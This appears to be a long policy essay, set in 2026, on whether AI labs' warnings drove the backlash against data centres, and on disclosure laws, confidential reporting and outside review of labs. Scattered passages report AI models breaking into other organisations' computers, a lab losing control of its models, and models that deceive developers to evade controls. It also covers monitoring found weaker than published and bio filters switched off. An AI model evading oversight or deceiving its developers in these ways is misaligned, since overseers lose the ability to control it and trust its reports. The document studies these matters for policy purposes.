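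OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after describing it as on hold. It said the new safety requirements were in place by then, but it had not published a standard that would let outsiders judge whether ten days was enough. A short pause disrupts a lab's work less than a long one, so a lab can more easily use it just to appear cautious.

The pause did not settle the doubts of OpenAI's critics in Congress. Casar objected to the missing logs, and the Senate investigation became public more than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pause. The critics were asking how the company had lost control of its models and whether it had told the whole story. Pausing training for two weeks may show that a lab takes a danger seriously, but investigators still need the lab's records to check whether its account is complete.

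## Did the labs' warnings turn the public against AI?

In 2026, Americans turned sharply against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, but there is little evidence that the labs' warnings were the main cause. In August, while OpenAI was still repairing its security after the Hugging Face break-in, investors and AI executives were arguing about whether warnings had harmed the whole industry. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for fuelling hostility to AI and to data centres. Other critics complain that the labs have warned people too little.

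### Baker and Sacks against Amodei

Baker made his case on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then wrote that the larger issue was how many serious people found the story believable, because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

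Baker's argument about public opinion doesn't depend on that rumour. He thinks that Amodei's warnings make people dislike AI, that people who dislike AI oppose data centres, and that this opposition endangers America's lead in AI. He wanted Amodei to present AI more positively, but that would help only if people believed the message.

Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company. In his view, Anthropic frightens officials into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He had discussed a similar "playbook" of certain AI companies in a16z's podcast interview *David Sacks* (2025). He also predicted that a licensing agency would leave models waiting for approval while Chinese labs moved ahead.

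Amodei answered on the social network X on 15 August. He pointed out that California's AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million, and that the tests he favours are stricter for the most advanced models. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, since a law designed to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to exempt them. Anthropic could still gain from regulation, because Amodei also supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and some of those compete with Anthropic's own. But a warning can frighten the public whether or not it is sincere, so knowing Anthropic's motives wouldn't show whether Baker was right.

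Amodei agreed that people had a negative view of AI but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that ordinary people had suspected for decades that companies, governments and the technology industry were looking for new ways to cheat them, so they would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer. He argued that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

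Amodei assumes in his reply that the distrust is older than AI, and that results can repair it but advertising can't. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he also said being honest about risks damages trust no more than ignoring them, and may damage it less. The Danish and American vaccine experiments give this claim some support, but the health authorities in them were not selling the vaccine. Amodei's explanation is also convenient for him, because he blames the industry's record and not his own statements.

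### The complaint that labs sound too calm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in MIRI's series of personal essays, examined the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025. None of the five stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a way to estimate the probability of disaster. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

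Some of the objections from Collman and his co-authors are about single phrases. Where Anthropic wrote that one set of safeguards "is appropriate for all of our current models", they would insert "we believe". Tests can miss a model's abilities, so the company was reporting a judgement as a fact.

Collman and colleagues also objected to how Anthropic handled poorly understood dangers. Its framework mentioned the risk of highly persuasive AI but made no commitments about it, because the subject was not yet well enough understood. They argued that a danger shouldn't be treated as small just because little is known about it.

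They argue that labs have a strong incentive to understate danger, because an honest estimate would put off investors and lead politicians to ask whether the labs should exist. Sacks thinks labs benefit from exaggerating the danger. Labs can have both incentives at once, because frightening claims about what a model can do may impress customers, even if a high estimate of the chance that it will kill people may get it banned.

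Other critics who share these fears complain that Amodei gives his bleakest estimates when an interviewer asks for them or deep inside long essays, and that Anthropic never displays them where a casual visitor to its website would notice. This is only partly fair. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opens with a long comparison to *The Lord of the Rings*, but it also says that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". That line was blunt enough that *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, used it as proof of alarmism.

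Collman and colleagues were right that the frameworks lacked numbers, as anyone could check, but their belief that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence is much more contested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent. Even a 5 per cent chance of disaster would be far too high for a reactor or an airliner, so the case for publishing an estimate doesn't depend on accepting MIRI's.

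Researchers could test whether calm wording misleads readers by showing people the same evidence with either a numerical range or a phrase such as "very low", which Anthropic used in its April risk update. They could then ask them how large they think the danger is. Baker and MIRI may be describing different documents. A lab that sounds alarming in interviews and reassuring in its framework gives people two conflicting accounts, as Metropolitan Edison and the regulators did at Three Mile Island.

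### When opinion changed

Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, has asked Americans every month whether they would support a data centre near them. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that opposition rose from 51 per cent in February 2026 to 75 per cent in August. A year earlier, more Republicans supported a nearby data centre than opposed one. By August, opposition exceeded support by 43 percentage points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats.

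These months included the Mythos warning, Amodei's June essay and the disclosure that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers. The timing fits Baker's explanation, but it also fits several others, because companies were building more data centres, AI was becoming more visible at work, and the midterm elections were approaching.

The movement against data centres was already large before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so the announcement can't have started it. Platformer cites an analysis by the research group Data Center Watch, which found that opposition had delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The number of organised groups doubled to 833. Opponents had reasons unrelated to the labs' warnings, including higher electricity bills and tax breaks for the companies. But Amodei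 had been warning about AI before 2026, and those earlier warnings may have contributed.

Earlier warnings had left few signs in public behaviour. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined online searches after leading scientists and executives signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Search records measure curiosity better than hostility, but a warning that changed many minds would probably have led some people to look it up.

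Opposition to local data centres rose by 24 percentage points in six months. To explain the whole rise directly, the labs' warnings would have had to turn 24 per cent of all adults against data centres. If the warnings reached a fifth of adults and persuaded one in ten of those, they would explain two of the 24 points. Nobody has measured how many people heard them. In *The American people really hate data centers*, an August 2026 essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that many did, writing that "no one knows who Dario Amodei is". Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction, was sorry to conclude that fear of it had contributed so little.

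People can also hear a warning second-hand, as Kasperson and colleagues described. The New Republic used Amodei's prediction of job losses to argue that a backlash was inevitable, so Baker is right that opponents quote AI executives against their own industry. But a writer who already dislikes AI companies would have found other material, so the quotation doesn't show that the warning changed anyone's mind.

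Opposition to AI kept rising even after Amodei and Altman toned down their predictions about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, Ma noted. This is weak evidence against Baker's view, because people may remember the first prediction and never hear the revision. Later polls will be no easier to interpret. On 12 September Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). Several labs had already disclosed break-ins by their models that summer, so a poll taken after the warning couldn't show whether the warning or the break-ins had frightened people.

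### Why people say they are opposed

Only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre, according to Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*, so most are not reacting to noise from one nearby. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the local disputes as a proxy for worries about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Both sources support one step in Baker's argument, that dislike of AI is linked to opposition to data centres, but they don't show where the dislike came from.

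When Gallup asked people why they opposed data centres, they mentioned AI less often than this would suggest. In an analysis that Mowshowitz quotes, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres. At most 41 per cent of that opposition (29 per cent of all Americans) came from concerns related to AI, and only 14 per cent (about 10 per cent of all Americans) came from negative views of AI itself. Warnings from AI executives could have influenced only some of these people. Mowshowitz cautions that people often don't know why they oppose something, and may mention water or electricity because it sounds more respectable than a general dislike of technology companies.

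Power lines are a rough comparison for data centres. Mowshowitz points out that they poll almost as badly as coal plants, even though no chief executive has warned that power lines might end humanity. Some opposition to data centres is therefore probably opposition to building anything. But that can't explain a 24-point rise in opposition to data centres in six months unless Americans also became more hostile to construction in general.

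Amodei's explanation has the same difficulty with timing. People do distrust AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and found that 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. But decades-old distrust doesn't explain why opinion changed so much in 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Gallup found trust in how businesses use AI had risen for two years before it fell. Something new must have happened, perhaps the spread of AI at work or the rush to build, and old suspicions may then have made people assume the worst.

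His remedy is untested too. A cure for cancer would presumably improve AI's reputation, but Mowshowitz notes that people resent the internet despite its enormous benefits. Vaccines have saved many lives, yet health authorities still struggle to persuade people to accept them.

Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to the industry, planned to spend $50 million defending data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Researchers could use the campaign as a rough test of Baker's remedy by comparing opinion in those states with opinion in similar states it has not reached. The comparison would be imperfect because the group chose its states for political reasons, but it would still be better evidence than a national trend. Mowshowitz expects arguments about the benefits to win over only a few per cent of people.

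Baker also said on *All-In* that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign against data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found a lack of evidence that China was paying local activists, although OpenAI had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write material against data centres.

### What experiments on AI warnings found

Experiments can show how a warning affects the people who read it, because researchers decide at random who sees it. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which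 read none.

The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. The researchers measured many outcomes, so they adjusted their significance tests to avoid mistaking chance results for real effects.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
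| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The larger third study did not reproduce the second study's drop of 0.42, which would have supported the distraction theory. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individual readers. It adds that warnings about extinction might still affect where governments direct funding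 and which dangers regulators study, which a survey of the public can't measure.

The first row matters most for Baker's claim. It shows that warnings change beliefs, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, the control group read nothing about AI, so part of the effect could come from reading any alarming news about AI. The second study also asked how people felt about AI, but the article's main results cover only capability, likelihood and impact. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe don't necessarily object to data centres.

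A longer and more forceful warning may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

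This gives MIRI some support, because newcomers who heard the blunt version became more worried. But it doesn't show that their new estimates were more accurate, and the experts became less worried. The participants had also chosen to attend, they answered the second survey straight after the event, and there was no comparison group. Few Americans spend an evening listening to an argument about extinction, so the result is weak evidence about national opinion.

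The subject of a warning seems to matter a great deal. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last. The method only ranks messages against one another, so a message in last place might still move people. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people tend to do poorly.

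Even so, the ranking suggests that Baker's argument fits Amodei's predictions about jobs better than his warnings about extinction. A capability disclosure such as the Mythos announcement reports what a model can already do, whereas whether a jobs prediction comes true depends on what employers, workers and governments decide over several years. Critics who treat both as "doom" could persuade a lab to suppress a useful warning about software flaws because people are angry about a jobs forecast.

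Researchers could test the effect of warnings directly by giving some people a capability disclosure, some a jobs forecast, some an account of AI's benefits, and the rest unrelated technology news. Several weeks later, they would ask everyone whether they trusted AI companies and would accept a data centre nearby. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that warnings make some people more worried about AI, but it isn't enough to estimate how much warnings added to the opposition in 2026, or to rule out that they added nothing.

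### Airlines and the word "safe"

Gioino thinks Amodei should learn from airlines, which rarely mention safety in their advertisements because the word reminds people of crashes. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn said the disaster finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

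Pan Am's experience is a better argument against false comfort than against warnings, because the airline had reassured people about a danger it could not control. That should worry anyone who wants labs to answer public hostility with cheerful advertising. Airlines also never stopped talking about danger. Crews still show passengers the exits before take-off, which is efficacy information, and government investigators publish what they learn from crashes. An airline can leave safety out of its advertisements partly because others are obliged to deal with it elsewhere. AI has much weaker arrangements of that kind, so if labs stopped discussing the dangers, people would often have no one else to tell them.

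The comparison fits Anthropic's own advertising better. One television commercial, "There's hope in hard questions", showed a burning house, facial recognition cameras scanning a crowd, and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman, a competitor, wrote that he had taken it for satire. Gioino believes ordinary viewers concluded that every AI company was bringing about a dystopia. That is a guess, but the commercial did show frightening pictures without describing any particular danger or what to do about it.

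Altman's "fear-based marketing" remark was easy to believe because danger and safety can both help a lab sell its products. Mowshowitz argues that the warnings are too bad at making the public like AI to be marketing. But Gioino notes that engineers, investors and corporate buyers tend to take the same warnings as a sign of diligence, so they could still be profitable even if they repel most people.

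Labs should therefore stop using danger to sell. A warning about a model's hacking ability shouldn't appear beside the model's price and programming scores, as it did when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Separating them might not reduce opposition to data centres, but it would give readers one less reason to distrust the warning. Safety is harder to leave out of sales material, because a hospital choosing a model needs to know how often its safeguards fail. The lab can give the hospital those failure rates and the test conditions, which are more useful than a slogan about putting safety first.

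## Confidential reporting and disclosure laws

Before telling the public, Anthropic told software developers about the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found. Software companies have long relied on this kind of coordinated disclosure. Since 2024, researchers have proposed a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities, labs have let outside reviewers read material withheld from the public, and three US states have made some reports mandatory.

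### Ninety days to repair a flaw

The software industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after someone discovers it, as Anthropic explained in its May update on Project Glasswing. If the developer releases a patch before then, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. A flaw found on 7 April would be published on 6 July if nobody repaired it, or around 21 June if a patch was ready on 7 May. A patch released on the last day would delay publication until day 135, the limit Anthropic had set for the flaws in its April post.

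Claude Mythos Preview found one such flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a real bank. By 22 May the flaw had a patch, and Anthropic published a short description and the flaw's official reference number but withheld the full technical analysis for some weeks.

The deadline pressures developers to act on reports they would rather ignore, because the details will be published anyway. But the delay means the public learns about flaws months after labs do, so outsiders underestimate how fast the models are improving.

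A disclosure timetable is harder to apply to a dangerous capability than to a software flaw. The developers of wolfSSL can fix a flaw in it, and the danger largely ends once users install the patch. No patch can protect people from a pathogen that a model helped design, so the details don't become safe to publish after a set period. A lab that reports such a capability in confidence should state at the start what event will end the secrecy, such as a competitor releasing a similar model.

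### From finder to coordinator to defender

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the software convention to AI. A dual-use capability is one that can serve both attackers and defenders. They proposed that a report about such a capability pass through three groups.

The finder, who may work for a lab or independently, collects evidence of the capability and reports it. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. A coordinator inside the US government receives and sorts all the reports, then passes the important ones to defenders, who investigate and respond. The defenders are mainly government agencies, organised into working groups each led by one agency, but they also include AI companies and firms that rent out computing power. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears about the capability.

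The paper works through two examples. In the first, a lab finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and AI developers use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing took a similar approach two years later, but Anthropic chose the defenders itself. In the second, someone improves a free biological design tool so that it gives real help with designing pathogens. Officials can't recall a tool that people have already downloaded, so they track its progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

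O'Brien and colleagues also explained why existing arrangements would not do this. Nobody had agreed which capabilities were dangerous enough to report, and those who found them had reasons to keep quiet. The reporting rule then in force, under President Biden's executive order on AI, was hard for the rest of the government to use. No agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that deceive their developers. Many experts they interviewed called the definitions too vague. A company afraid of punishment might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one unsure of its legal protection might report nothing.

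Parts of this system now exist, but Congress has not created the coordinator, Biden's order is no longer in force, and federal testing is voluntary. In 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). California has an office that receives confidential reports and may pass them to the federal government, but it has no network of defenders ready to act on them.

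### What competing labs may tell each other

Labs could also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the agreement works.

Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, limits such sharing. Felstead lists the main worries as agreements that restrict output, fix prices or divide up markets, and exchanges of competitively sensitive information. Telling rivals about a new jailbreak doesn't restrict anyone's output, but an agreement among several labs to pause training until they have better safeguards restricts what each can sell, even if their motive is safety. Sharing training plans and release dates is a less clear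 case, because rivals' plans are what a lab would most want to know before deciding whether it can slow down, but they are also commercially sensitive.

Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop a company's lawyers from approving a useful exchange of information. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination were legal. Felstead suggests that Congress could protect such coordination by law, or regulators could issue guidance.

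Private sharing also has problems unrelated to the law. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that people had tried to set up private programmes for labs to share evidence and had found it very difficult. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, in practice, labs learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports. If that is right, a lab that moves its safety findings into a confidential channel may keep them from its competitors' safety teams as well as their product teams.

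### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law makes some disclosures public and restricts others to officials.

| What a large developer must disclose in California | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
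| Its safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year, with important changes published within 30 days |
| A report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | Before or at release |
| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
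| A critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

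New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, which they may redact on grounds similar to those in California. They must report critical safety incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

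Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits. Auditors could compare a lab's public statements with its internal records, which readers of a redacted framework can't do.

These laws cover incidents more thoroughly than capabilities. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it as a theft or loss of control. The break-in could still have counted under another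 category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The California law also does not require a lab to warn the people who could defend against a new capability. If a lab finds that its unreleased model can break into browsers, it must cover catastrophic risks in its summary for the state, but it does not have to tell the browser makers. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal would have filled that gap.

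### Reviewers who read the withheld pages

A confidential report is more useful if someone independent can compare it with the public version. In its April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show some outside reviewers the passages it had redacted and ask them whether each redaction was appropriate.

METR has done several such reviews. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated version that anticipated changes Anthropic planned to make. This let the public see the original objections and how far the company had responded to them.

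For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR read the full internal version of the August report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its wishes was low. The reviewers' best guess was the same, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

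So anyone who read only the redacted report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and outside reviewers were able to say so without publishing the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. They could catch a misleading redaction, but they would probably have missed a problem that the company had overlooked or had also left out of the internal version.

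A new agreement, announced on 15 October, dealt with that weakness. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its staff, and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

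Anthropic used that power almost at once, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had redacted nothing under the old terms, but METR had also seen much less, so there was less to redact.

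METR was allowed to say that it had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still had to take a lot on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second opinion would be most valuable for evidence of this kind.

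In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In a part of the private version that became public, the company put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out the doubt, and 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below 2.

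METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Publishing "about 2, and possibly more" in August would have told rivals almost nothing extra, so protecting a technical lead was a poor reason to omit the uncertainty.

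### Leaks, insiders and hidden danger

Each additional recipient of a confidential report makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5 per cent with five recipients and about 39 per cent with 50. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses.

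The risk of leaks is a reason to divide the information, so that a hospital's security team learns which software to update and only a few specialists see how the attack works. It's a weaker reason to keep everything inside the lab, because labs leak too. The first outsiders to read the warning about Mythos Preview found it on Anthropic's misconfigured website.

Confidential channels also give their members an advantage over outsiders. The companies that repaired their software with Mythos Preview in April gained a head start on smaller competitors as well as on criminals, and a new AI developer outside the Frontier Model Forum may never hear the warnings that members exchange. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a government coordinator choose the recipients, which is fairer than leaving the choice to a company that may sell to them. A fixed date for telling everyone else would limit the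 advantage further.

The most serious objection is that secrecy protects the lab from the public. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Dario Amodei had compared evaluators working inside labs to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Gyges replied that a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges is right that METR lacks that authority, though the critical review in October is some evidence that METR's ties to the industry don't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. Laws like Illinois's could supply part of the missing authority by requiring outside audits.

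Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, have no part in setting its standards. Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2 and now head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about the new arrangement. EconoTimes reported that she thought expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

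Labs can publish a good deal about dangerous capabilities without helping an attacker. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose that labs should at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set beforehand, and should report test results both with and without safeguards. They tested two OpenAI models that scored about equally well on potentially dangerous chemistry. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15 per cent. Publishing only the chemistry scores or only the compliance rates would have misled readers, and publishing both would not teach anyone chemistry. They also want government institutes to test the versions without safeguards, under strict security.

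### Whether routine reports sound less like boasts

A lab that chooses when to issue a warning also controls when it gets attention. A requirement to publish every few months limits that choice, so readers can't infer the lab's motives or progress from the date of a report. Rivals can still learn from the contents. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) refers to an unreleased system as "Model 2", which revealed to rivals that the system existed.

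Regular reports have also disclosed facts that no company would choose to advertise. The August report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also lowered its February assessment. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes other lapses disclosed in the August report, including AI agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

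Constantin's headline shows that a scheduled report can still cause alarm. But this report is hard to call marketing, and its admissions give readers a reason to take the rest of it more seriously. The effect is weaker for claims about capability, because a claim that AI has nearly doubled a company's research speed will impress investors whether it appears in a press release or on page 90 of a compulsory report.

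Routine reporting can also become uninformative. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that labs published test scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet the company placed it below its "High" threshold and didn't say what result would have put it above. He also found that labs often elicited less capability from their models than a determined user could. Meta had ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly on the basis of such tests. When other researchers later repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent.

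A duty to publish a summary won't fix that, because a lab can comply by publishing a page of unexplained numbers. Lawmakers could also ask for the lab's reasoning, including what result would have changed its conclusion. In the formal model of two labs, accidents became more likely when labs had to publish every proven danger and less likely when they had to report confidentially. It therefore seems best for routine public reports to cover safeguards, errors and overall judgements of risk, and for details of a new capability to go first to officials and defenders.

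### A curve that rivals can read

Some disclosures are aimed at rival labs. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. He suggested that labs adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

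Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. The curve contains no method that a competitor could copy, but it helps competitors judge how fast Anthropic has been improving. That could encourage a lab just behind to hurry. It could also reassure a lab that had been hurrying because of a rumour, as OpenAI did over the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had shared its curve first, so each company learned about the other's position in return for revealing its own. Neither was announcing a new product or danger.

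A limit based on loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could stay under the limit while its model became much better at hacking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing three other figures, which outside evaluators would check: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power.

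Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. This showed rivals that they could get further with less computing power than they might have thought. It also matters to legislators, because California and New York use the same figure to define a frontier model. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so its law may cover some of these models if Kaplan's figure leaves that training out. If his figure includes everything, a lab could release one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish a report on it under either law.
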